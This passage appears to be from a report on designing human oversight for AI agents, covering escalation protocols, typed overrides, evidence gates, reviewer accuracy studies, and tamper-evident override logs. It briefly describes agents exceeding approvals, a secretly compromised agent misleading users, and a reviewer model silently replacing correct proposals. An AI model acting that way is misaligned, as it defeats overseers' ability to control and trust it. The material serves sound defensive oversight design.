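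Dual authorisation is better suited to deletion. NIST lists specific versions of it for deleting or destroying backups and for wiping storage media. Under the version for system changes, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, both people should have the expertise to judge the change, and both are accountable for it. By that standard, the database manager would be a poor second approver in case B, because he cannot tell whether the lawyer has read the order correctly. The need for expertise also limits how much the retailer can rotate approvers, since few people there know the lawsuit. It could keep the lead lawyer as first approver and alternate the second between her deputy and outside counsel.

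HEM has no obvious place for a second approver. It closes a case as soon as the engine accepts a valid approval, and it rejects every later answer. The retailer would need to collect both signatures before submitting the decision, or change the protocol so that the first approval leaves the case open. The same applies in case C, where two lawyers must agree.

### Overrides in a fixed format

Step 3 works only if the operator's answer has a form that software can read. A lawyer who replies "fine for anything outside the dates" has made a decision, but the gate cannot enforce it. Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Authority Injection*, propose typed overrides for supervisors who need to correct an AI system that assigns jobs to a team of robots. There are three types:

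- A constraint adds a limit that the system does not know about, such as a robot's failing battery. It generally lasts until the supervisor lifts it.
- A priority makes a task or a class of tasks more urgent and expires when the work is complete.
- A strategy sets a general approach, such as keeping robots in separate zones. It lasts for a chosen number of planning rounds or until the mission ends.

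Among overrides, constraints outrank priorities, and priorities outrank strategies. A newer override replaces an older one of the same type for the same robot or task. The supervisor submits each override through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between language models and tools. A server rejects the override if a required field is missing or invalid, or if the caller lacks the supervisor's credential. The planning model can read the overrides but cannot create, change or delete them.

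The retailer could use the same idea with its own types. A waiver form would require the policy clause and would not accept a statute or court order as the rule to set aside. A form for legal determinations would require a list of records and a paragraph of the order, with free text only for the explanation. The retailer should not copy the rule that newer overrides replace older ones, because a later approval by someone less qualified could then erase the lawyer's finding. Tran and colleagues assume a single trusted supervisor and acknowledge that multiple supervisors would need a way to settle conflicts between them.

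Their system also puts the overrides at the start of the model's prompt and does not enforce them when the model acts. The model cannot tamper with the overrides but can ignore them, so the retailer would have to put its typed answers in the policy engine instead.

Tran and colleagues tested nine models on eight simulated robot tasks, running each combination five times. Among the 71 combinations with usable results, the overrides raised the success rate in 18, lowered it in 13 and left it unchanged in 40. When one job was impossible to reach, a constraint raised three models' success rates from 0% to 75%. But when an urgent job appeared partway through, a priority override lowered one model's success rate from 80% to 0% and another's from 80% to 17%. A model's size did not predict whether it would benefit.

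Another weakness of the comparison is that the baseline models received no instruction from the supervisor, so the test compares having the information with not having it. It does not show that a typed override works better than the same instruction in ordinary prose, although that expected advantage was the reason for proposing the format.

### What evidence checks prevent and what they cost

Requiring checkable evidence at step 4 will stop some bad overrides, but also some good ones. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) measured this trade-off using language models as the reviewers, with no human participants.

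Each task offered seven options, and the reviewer had to find the best one within a fixed limit. In 96 tasks, the options were policies affecting seven imaginary people, one of whom had guaranteed protection. In the other 96, they were portfolios of public projects, with a maximum budget and a minimum level of coverage for a protected group. The reviewer saw each task three times, once with a correct proposal, once with one that broke the limit, and once with one that respected the limit but was not the best.

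Ali then applied two rules to the same reviews. Under broad override, the reviewer's recommendation replaced the proposal whenever the software could read it. Under the evidence gate, it did so only if the reviewer's figures, checked mechanically against the task data, showed that the proposal broke the limit and the replacement did not. The table shows what changed with the evidence gate, as numbers of tasks out of 96:

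| Tasks | Reviewer | Correct proposals protected from a wrong change | Repairs of broken limits lost | Improvements lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Qwen3-8B | 85 | 0 | 2 |
| Policies | Mistral-Small-24B | 85 | 0 | 6 |
| Projects | Qwen3-8B | 57 | 2 | 49 |
| Projects | Mistral-Small-24B | 39 | 0 | 84 |

The gate allows changes only where a limit is broken, so it was bound to protect correct proposals and to block improvements to proposals that already respected the limit. The experiment shows how large these effects are. On the policy tasks, the gate prevented a great deal of harm while blocking little improvement. On the project tasks, Mistral was good at improving mediocre proposals, but the gate blocked most of those improvements.

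Which rule is better therefore depends on how often the original proposals are correct. Let $H$ be the number of correct proposals the gate protects and $I$ the number of improvements it loses. If no proposal breaks the limit, and a spoiled proposal counts $w$ times as much as a missed improvement, the gate is better when the share of correct proposals exceeds

$$\frac{I}{wH + I}$$

The threshold for Mistral on the project tasks is $84/(39+84) = 68\%$ with $w = 1$ and 18% with $w = 10$. In case B, wrongly deleting evidence is far worse than keeping a record too long, which favours a strict evidence check. Waiving a minor refund rule may not justify such a strict check.

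Ali's test is only loosely comparable to the retailer's case, because the agent's proposal stood in the test if the evidence failed, whereas at the retailer the hold stays in place. The gate can also check only part of a legal determination. Software can confirm that 12 customers have no recorded purchase in certain years, but a lawyer has to decide whether a document is relevant to a claim. Ali also warns that a gate enforces a requirement even if it is incomplete. If the retailer's form covered only online purchases, the gate would release the records of customers who bought in shops.

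Asking for more detail in a review doesn't necessarily help either. When Ali required one extra figure in reviews of the policy tasks, Mistral repaired a broken limit in 85% of its reviews, down from 100%. Across the three kinds of proposal, 38 of its 288 answers no longer fitted the required format.

In a follow-up with 48 of the policy tasks, the reviewing model could keep the proposal, replace it or escalate. Neither model escalated in any of the 288 reviews. Each task included the figures needed to check the proposal, so a competent reviewer might never have had to escalate. But Qwen kept 19 of the 48 proposals that broke the limit, along with all 48 correct ones. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones and never reported that it could not verify the comparison. Both models were small, and Ali did not test a route to a human. Still, a deployer that puts a second model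 between its agent and its lawyers should not rely on that model alone to recognise when a lawyer is needed.

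## How well people decide the cases they are sent

The gate can confirm that the lawyer in case B signed an approval, but not that she read the preservation order first. Direct evidence about lawyers in her position is lacking. The nearest studies involve programmers, doctors and paid volunteers, and most gave people seconds or minutes to decide, whereas she has 24 hours.

### People supervising agents

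Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of the requests should be refused, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Planting a bad command is a better test of whether people catch one. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the study to support making that classifier the default, and the testers might have been more careful with their own code, but the gap between 13.6% and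 89% is very large.

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They may think harder about a plan than about a single command, but they may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. This is weak evidence that the retailer should ask the lawyer one substantive question about the order instead of sending her 340 deletion prompts.

People without a software background did better in a slower and simpler test. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions. While 79% of them refused to let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling, only 12% stopped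 it from calling the airport to confirm the flight, probably because the call sounds helpful.

Experts also miss errors in work that looks finished. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 programmers to complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, and the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts. In 79% of the attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. So the retailer should choose operators for their knowledge of the lawsuit, and shouldn't treat their confidence as evidence that they are right.

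People are even worse at noticing problems when the agent itself is working against them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with a secretly compromised agent. With only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% reported something unusual or answered "unsure". A reminder beside every response raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the task raised it to 25%. The exact rates are doubtful because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people but reports results for groups of 183, 60 and 60.

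Reviewers decide poorly partly because of what they see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. Showing more detail does not always help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in long step-by-step displays. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the deciding fact is sometimes not in the action itself. A deletion call with 12 customer numbers looks the same whether or not a court order covers them.

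### Drug-safety alerts

Medicine has a much longer record of people overriding software. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, the prescribing system shows a warning, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such systems. Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and between 29% and 100% of the overrides were appropriate, depending on the study and the kind of alert.

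*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered 24,849 drug interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where many unimportant warnings had already been screened out. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts. The researchers then examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. Clinicians who override less often may have a different error rate.

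A doctor who overrides an alert may still act on it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%). *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* notes that the system counts a warning as overridden even if the doctor then stops one of the drugs or orders a heart test.

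The override rate is therefore a poor measure of how carefully people decide. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends that managers also monitor response times, reasons and later harm. The retailer should be even more cautious about copying doctors' tolerance for overrides. A drug warning is usually generic and the doctor knows the patient, so the doctor often has good reason to dismiss it. But a preservation order applies to the retailer specifically, and once a record is deleted, nobody can monitor the results and reverse the decision.

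### Automation bias, alert fatigue and deference

Automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking, can affect even the first decision of the day. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. All the students had the same accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. In case B, a lawyer who receives a list headed "12 records outside the order" may check those 12 and never ask whether the purchase data are complete.

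*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined whether alert fatigue arises because clinicians have too much to process or because they stop responding to alerts they have seen before. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same patient visit, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. Workload itself had no detectable effect, and responses to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time. Tiredness may therefore matter less than the number of alerts and how often they are repeated.

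Even the effect of repeated alerts is hard to interpret outside an experiment. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* also found that each further alert made an override more likely, but many patients had already taken the drug without trouble, so their doctors had a good reason to ignore the repeated alerts.

How much people defer to a recommendation depends on how confidently it is worded. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that a language model can sound sure whether or not it is competent. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of wording in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" to the engine's answers made people agree with it less and answer more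 accurately, apparently because they followed fewer of its mistakes. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of chatbots that give cybersecurity advice, found that people are also poor at recognising bad advice on subjects they don't know well. An American litigator in case C should be especially wary of an agent's confident summary of European law.

These mechanisms need different remedies. Rest might help with fatigue, but it won't stop a rested reviewer from relying on an incomplete list. Better wording won't help a reviewer who has stopped reading.

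### Green's objection: oversight as an excuse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and government, surveys 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that such policies can make matters worse. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as reliably catching an algorithm's errors, and that the promise of oversight reassures the public and makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

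The retailer could make the same mistake. It might deploy an agent that often misreads court orders, tell customers that a lawyer reviews every conflict, and postpone fixing the agent because the lawyer is there.

Green's first step is too strong if it means review never works. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault gave staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could see other information about the family, so they had some basis for doubting the score.

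In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the people alone outperformed the AI, and to worsen results when the AI outperformed the people. The lawyer in case B probably outperforms the agent, because she knows the lawsuit better. A manager who checks routine refunds against the same screen that the agent uses may not. The retailer would still have to test this, as Green asks.

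### Elish's objection: the nearest human takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish examines who is blamed when an automated system fails. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, the part that crumples in a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, but the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where much of the blame fell on the operators. An indicator in their control room had shown that the system had signaled a valve to close, but not that the valve had stayed open.

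A later case fits her argument only partly. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a video on her phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's inadequate oversight of its drivers and its failure to address their complacency. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had real control over the car and misused it, but Uber had given her a monitoring job that people are known to do badly.

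Blaming the operator is more reasonable when she had a fair chance to catch the error, which the experiments suggest takes time and information about the problem. Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The extra time may not alone explain the better results, since fixing a defect also takes time. The programmers readily noticed defects when a failed check pointed to the problem. An operator with two minutes and no access to the purchase data is in a position close to that of the operators at Three Mile Island.

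Staffing is therefore part of the answer to Elish. In the earlier example, the retailer's detector produces 109 escalations a day, most of them false. If each took 20 minutes to review properly, reviewing them all would take about 36 hours of work a day. A single operator would have to rush nearly all of them, and her name on each approval would be little evidence of who caused a mistake. With 14 escalations a day, the work would take less than five hours.

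### Fewer escalations and better requests

Reducing escalations helps if it removes the ones that aren't worth reading. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose staff received 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant on later review. The centre redesigned the alert system, cut alerts by 75%, and found that clinicians accepted it better. This is a second-hand account of one centre with no comparison group.

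Cutting prompts in other ways can backfire. In one version of Yan's experiment, 35 people set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. When the agent asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who saw every action. The groups were not fully comparable, because Yan added participants to the rules group after the random assignment, and the study doesn't explain why the approval rates differed. People who had set rules may have felt that they had already protected themselves.

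Grouping the 340 deletions into one escalation avoids this risk, because it cuts repetition without asking the lawyer to set rules in advance.

Neutral wording helps, but only so much. Sato's rules against slanted descriptions are aimed at deference, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that wording matters. However, Yan's prompts already described each action without recommending approval, and people still approved many that went too far. A stronger approach is to have the operator answer before she sees the agent's recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar methods on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People using these methods followed fewer wrong recommendations than people who simply received an explanation with the advice. They also liked these methods least, so a deployer should probably save them for irreversible actions.

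### Planting test cases

A deployer can measure its reviewers' accuracy by occasionally sending them a case with a known answer. For case B, a test request might list a customer as outside the preservation order even though the attached purchase history shows that he bought the product. The gate must identify the request as a test and block any deletion, whatever the operator answers.

Airport X-ray machines already work this way, inserting images of weapons into scans of real luggage. One reason is that people are worse at finding rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback improved detection of rare ones.

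Feedback may help people who supervise agents too. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers how their first three solutions had performed, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice could explain some of the increase. The benefit of seeing a failure may also fade quickly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is very uncertain because there were so few attempts, but it suggests that one training exercise a year would not be enough.

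A short series of tests can expose a poor reviewer. Someone who catches only half of bad requests has a $0.5^5 \approx 3\%$ chance of passing five tests in a row. Testing is also a better first step than adding another approver. Two people who each caught 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, would together catch $1 - 0.864^2 \approx 25\%$ if their mistakes were independent, and less if they tended to miss the same actions.

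Tests add to the queue, and obvious ones will make reviewers look better than they are. If managers use the results mainly to punish operators, they create the problem that Elish describes.

### Enforced rest

HEM, Sato's draft protocol, tries to detect a tired approver and stop her from approving anything else for a while. Before it accepts an approval, the system computes a readiness score between 0 and 1:

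$$R = 0.25L + 0.20V + 0.20W + 0.20D + 0.15E$$

Each component also runs from 0 to 1. $L$ falls as the operator answers faster than her usual speed, and reaches 0 below three seconds per decision. $V$ falls as she repeats the same answer, and $W$ is the share of recommended written reasons that she supplied. $D$ falls as her session gets longer, and $E$ falls with signs of strong emotion.

The system blocks her approvals when $R$ is below 0.40 and at least one of these signals is also present:

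- Her response time over the last five approvals has dropped by more than 60% from her baseline for the session.
- She has given three or more approvals in a row in under 10 seconds each.
- She has supplied fewer than 10% of the recommended reasons.

The rest lasts 30 minutes by default, but a deployer can set it to between 10 minutes and 24 hours. Sato requires a second person in the chain who can take over. After the rest, the system must show the operator every waiting case again.

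Sato describes the default thresholds as calibrated for general enterprise use, but presents no measurements to support them and leaves their adjustment to different countries' workplace rules as an open issue. The formula also gives some odd results:

| Operator | $L$ | $V$ | $W$ | $D$ | $E$ | Score | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in her session, approves ten identical requests in two seconds each, gives no reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | Yes |
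| The same, but pastes a stock reason into each approval | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | No |
| At the end of a long session, takes her usual time over ten identical requests, gives no reasons | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | No, by the narrowest margin |

The second operator is no more careful than the first, but her stock text keeps her above the threshold. A deployer could fix this by blocking approvals based on speed alone, but that might also interrupt someone who is working quickly because they correctly recognise ten identical cases.

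Another of Sato's rules could cancel an operator's rest when it is most needed. If more than 40% of the escalations behind the low score came from one agent session in the last 15 minutes, the system raises an alert instead of enforcing the rest. The rule is meant to stop an attacker from tiring out an operator. Sato's example of fatigue is a purchasing agent that sends 47 requests in 90 minutes. If they all come from one session, the rule would probably treat the agent as an attacker and let the operator keep approving.

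The evidence for the components is mixed. Dissanayake and colleagues found that time on task separated good reviews from bad ones, which supports measuring speed. Heart measurements, breathing measurements and keystroke rate did not separate them. The programmers who fixed hidden defects spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading.

Evidence that a break restores judgement is weaker. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges, most of them on parole requests. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session and returned to about 65% after a food break. Critics replied that prisoners without lawyers tended to be heard last before a break, which could explain part of the pattern.

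The benefit of rest is also limited. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. If a 30-minute break had restored them completely, they would still have approved more than four in five dangerous commands.

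## What the override record contains and how it is protected

The lawyer in case B may have left the retailer by the time somebody asks why 12 of the 340 records no longer exist. By then, the court may have clarified its order, and a shop may have corrected its sales data. To judge her decision fairly, an auditor needs to know what she saw and what the rules required on the day she signed.

### The fields in case B

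AWS advises deployers to log every oversight decision with the reviewer's identity, the reasons and the time. An auditor with only those items could identify the lawyer but not check which version of the order she read or which records she released. The fuller record proposed below uses invented names and clause numbers.

| Field | Entry in case B | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Delete 340 customer records; full tool call attached | What the agent would have done without the block |
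| Rules in conflict | Retention policy, clause 4, version 7. Preservation order, paragraph 3, as first issued; no clarification found on Tuesday at 10:01 | Whether the operator applied the text in force at the time |
| What the operator saw | Copies of the escalation request, the order, and the online, shop and returns data | Whether she had the facts she needed |
| Operator | Joan Petrie, lead counsel in the lawsuit; in the register of operators for preservation orders | Who decided, and whether she was entitled to |
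| Decision | Legal determination: the order covers 328 records but not the other 12. Keep the 328 and delete the 12. | Whether she interpreted the law or waived a policy |
| Legal basis | Paragraph 3, which covers customers who bought the product from 2021 to 2023 | Whether the cited text supports the decision |
| Reasons | None of the three data sources lists a purchase by these 12 customers in those years. A purchase under another name would change the answer. | Which facts the decision depends on |
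| Limits | These 12 customer numbers, the deletion tool, one use, until Tuesday at 16:00 | Whether the agent stayed within the approval |
| Second approver | Daniel Marsh, deputy counsel, who read paragraph 3 and the data himself | Whether another competent person agreed |
| Times | Hold: Monday 09:12. Request opened: 13:40. First signature: 16:00. Second signature: Tuesday 10:00. | Whether the approvals came before the action and left time for review |
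| Outcome | 328 records marked as protected at 10:02; 12 deleted by 10:04; no errors | Whether the agent did what the operators allowed |

Versions of court orders matter because courts revise them. In OpenAI's case, a lawyer could reasonably have treated an Enterprise chat as covered by the order on 20 May and as outside it on 28 May.

The retailer should store copies of what the operator saw, because a link would show the auditor the current data instead. If a shop reports a missing sale in March, an auditor following a link to the sales database would see a sale that the operator couldn't have seen in January, and a careful decision would look careless.

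A reader can answer fewer of these questions from the log in HEM. Sato requires nine fields for every decision, which identify the case, the agent's session and mandate, what triggered the escalation, who decided, the type of decision and the time. If the operator attaches conditions to an approval, the log must include them in full, but it need not include the paragraph of the order or a copy of the escalation request. The retailer still has to keep the request somewhere, because without it nobody can check what an approval was for.

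In addition to the items in the table above, HEM logs both versions when the enforcement software replaces a slanted description with a neutral one. An auditor can then see how the agent described the choice before the software corrected it.

### A named person and a signature

If the record names only an account called "legal-team", any of five people could have approved the deletion, and each of them can deny it. American drug regulation has long dealt with this problem. eCFR's *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), in the US government's online edition of federal regulations, sets the conditions under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper ones.

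Under section 11.50, a signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. This information must also appear whenever someone displays or prints the record.

A retailer would be most likely to leave out the meaning of each signature. In case B, the colleague who looked up the shop sales vouches for that search, Petrie vouches for a reading of the order, and Marsh vouches for having checked that reading himself. If all three signatures mean only "approved", the colleague may later have to answer for a legal question that nobody asked him. In case A, the lawyer's signature would mean "this order is genuine and names these records", and the policy owner's would mean "I waive the disclosure rule for them".

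Part 11 also ties each signature to one person. The company must verify the person's identity before issuing the signature and may never reassign it. A signature that does not use biometrics needs at least two components, such as an identification code and a password. The company must also ensure that nobody can use another person's signature without a third person's help. A system that lets an administrator reset Petrie's password and then sign as her, without anyone else's help, would not meet this requirement.

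One of the rules requires both signature components only for the first signing in a continuous session, and just one for later signings. This is too lenient for irreversible deletions. It saves time for a laboratory technician who signs 50 entries in a morning, but a lawyer who signs two or three determinations a week can enter both components every time.

The regulation requires each signature to be linked to its record so that nobody can copy the signature onto another record by ordinary means. A digital signature provides this link. Petrie's device holds a private key, which is a secret number. Software combines the key with the text of her decision to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. If someone later adds a thirteenth customer number to the decision, the check fails.

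This protects only the text that goes into the calculation. In HEM the operator's signature covers neither the list of records nor her reasons, so someone who intercepted the submission could replace the reasons before the system stored them. The retailer should have operators sign every field they are responsible for, along with a fingerprint of the material they saw. (A fingerprint here is a short number that software calculates from a document, and it changes if the document does.)

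A valid signature also does not establish that the signer had authority. Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. The same is true of a human approver. The record should therefore include a copy of Petrie's entry in the register of operators, because the register will change when she changes jobs.

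A signature also cannot prove that Petrie was at the keyboard, because she might have given her password to an assistant before a holiday. Part 11 relies on deterrence, requiring written policies that hold people responsible for anything done under their signatures.

The retailer has no duty to follow Part 11, which covers only records that the FDA's rules require. Part 11 is still a good model for recording who signed an override, but not why, since a signer can comply without explaining anything. The FDA's separate rules for non-clinical laboratory studies do require a stated reason for any change to automated data.

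### Reason codes and free text

Sato gives operators eight codes for their reasons, including regulatory compliance, safety assessment, operational judgment, contractual obligation and insufficient context. The codes are quick to choose and easy to count. If operators choose contractual obligation for half of a month's approvals, the retailer may want to fix a rule in its policy engine.

A code explains a single case poorly. "Regulatory compliance" would fit Petrie's decision, but it would also fit the decision of someone who misread the order and chose to delete all 340 records. In Alanazi and colleagues' study, the most common reason doctors gave was that they would monitor the patient. That only describes a plan, and someone still has to check the patient's notes to find out whether the doctor carried it out.

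The operators' codes also don't distinguish between waiving a policy and interpreting the law, which is the distinction that matters most here. Sato has a separate list of codes for why a written policy sends a case to a person, with one code for legal requirements and another for internal policy. Both could be added to the operators' list.

Free text can hold the facts, but a busy operator will paste the same sentence into every case. "Outside scope of order" takes four words and is useless to an auditor. A better form uses codes for what software has to read, such as the type of override and the rule concerned, and then asks three short questions:

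- Which words of the policy or the law decide the matter?
- Which facts connect them to these records?
- What new fact would change the answer?

The third question is the hardest to answer with stock text, and the answer is useful if new facts emerge. Petrie wrote that a purchase under another name would change her answer, so if one of the 12 customers turns out to have married and changed her name in 2022, the retailer will know at once that it has to reopen the case. There is no direct evidence that these questions lead to better decisions. In Ali's experiment, requiring one extra figure made a reviewing model worse at repairing errors, which is a reason to test the form before adding a fourth question.

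### When HEM requires reasons

HEM stores an operator's reasons in a Decision Rationale Record. It contains a code, a free-text explanation, a "safety basis" and an optional reference, for example to a regulation or a contract clause. Nobody can change it once the system has stored it. Whether an operator has to write one depends on what she decides:

| Decision | Are reasons required? |
|---|---|
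| End the agent's session | Yes, with a safety basis |
| Approve with constraints | Recommended |
| Approve | Optional |
| Approve, with or without constraints, in medicine, aviation or nuclear operations | Yes, with a safety basis |

In case C, which HEM would class as a conflict between jurisdictions, a lawyer who ends the session must therefore describe the safety or risk grounds, but she can leave the form blank if she approves the transfer of European customers' data to the United States.

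Sato does not explain this choice, but there are reasonable arguments for it. Ending a session revokes the agent's authority and may stop its whole task, so whoever does it should say why. Approvals are far more common, and people who have to explain every one may stop thinking about what they write. At three minutes each, written reasons for the 109 daily escalations in the earlier example would take about five and a half hours. The policy engine also checks an approved action again before it runs, which catches some mistakes.

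These arguments are weak in case C. The case reached a person because the software could not resolve the conflict, so a second check by the same software adds little. The retailer can restart a session tomorrow, but it cannot retrieve data it has sent to an American litigant. Volume is also less of a problem with a well-designed detector, since 14 escalations a day would take only 42 minutes to write up.

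It would be better if the duty to give reasons depended on the consequences of the decision. An operator should give reasons whenever her decision lets the agent do something irreversible or relies on a reading of the law, but a code is enough when she waives a minor refund rule. Case C would need reasons whichever way the lawyers decide, because refusing may breach the subpoena. Ending the session of an agent stuck in a loop would need only a line.

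The draft is also unfinished on this point. By definition, the safety basis stays empty unless the operator ends the session, but the rule for medicine, aviation and nuclear operations requires every approval to include one. Sato reserves another decision type, "approve with legal basis", that would suit cases B and C well, but the system does not support it yet and returns an error when someone submits it.

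Sato forbids the enforcement software to judge the quality of the reasons, which he calls a matter for human governance. The software checks only that the required fields are present, so an explanation consisting of a single full stop would presumably pass. This seems harsh on auditors, but having a language model grade the explanations would cause other problems. Operators would learn to write whatever the model accepted, and it might reject a sound but novel argument. A lawyer whose correct but unusual reading kept failing the test would feel pressure to change her wording or her decision.

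Without judging the argument, software can still confirm that the order has a paragraph 3, that 12 and 328 add up to 340, and that the explanation is not a copy of one of the last ten. HEM includes a simple measure of this kind, which counts the decisions made with and without reasons in each session. An operator can raise the count of decisions with reasons by entering just a full stop each time, so only someone who reads a sample of the explanations can judge whether they are good.

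### A worked hash chain

Even honest reasons are of little use if someone can rewrite them later. A hash chain makes such changes visible. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-size number called a fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing one entry changes its fingerprint and all the later ones.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which nobody can work out by hand in reasonable time. A toy version shows the principle. Let $m_i$ be the number in entry $i$ and $h_i$ its fingerprint, with $h_0 = 0$ and

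$$h_i = (7h_{i-1} + 3m_i) \bmod 1000$$

The last part means that only the final three digits count. Suppose that the retailer's log has three entries. The system held 340 records, Petrie approved 12 deletions, and the agent went beyond its approval and deleted 21. The fingerprints are:

- $h_1 = 3 \times 340 = 1020$, which gives 20
- $h_2 = 7 \times 20 + 3 \times 12 = 176$
- $h_3 = 7 \times 176 + 3 \times 21 = 1295$, which gives 295

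An employee who wants to hide the mistake changes the approval from 12 to 21. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets different results from the second entry onwards:

| Entry | Original number | Original fingerprint | Altered number | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records held | 340 | 20 | 340 | 20 |
| Deletions approved | 12 | 176 | 21 | 203 |
| Records deleted | 21 | 295 | 21 | 484 |

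If the stored fingerprints are still 176 and 295, the auditor knows that someone has changed the log. Removing the second entry would not help the employee, because the last fingerprint would be 203 instead of 295. Swapping entries or inserting a new one would also make the fingerprints stop matching.

The toy function is easy to cheat because an approval for 1,012 deletions has the same fingerprint as one for 12. SHA-256 has $2^{256}$ possible fingerprints, and nobody has found a practical way to produce two texts with the same fingerprint.

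An employee who controls the whole log can replace 176 with 203 and 295 with 484, which makes the altered chain consistent. The employee can also cut off the last entry, because the first two form a valid chain without it. To detect either change, someone outside the employee's control has to hold a copy of the latest fingerprint.

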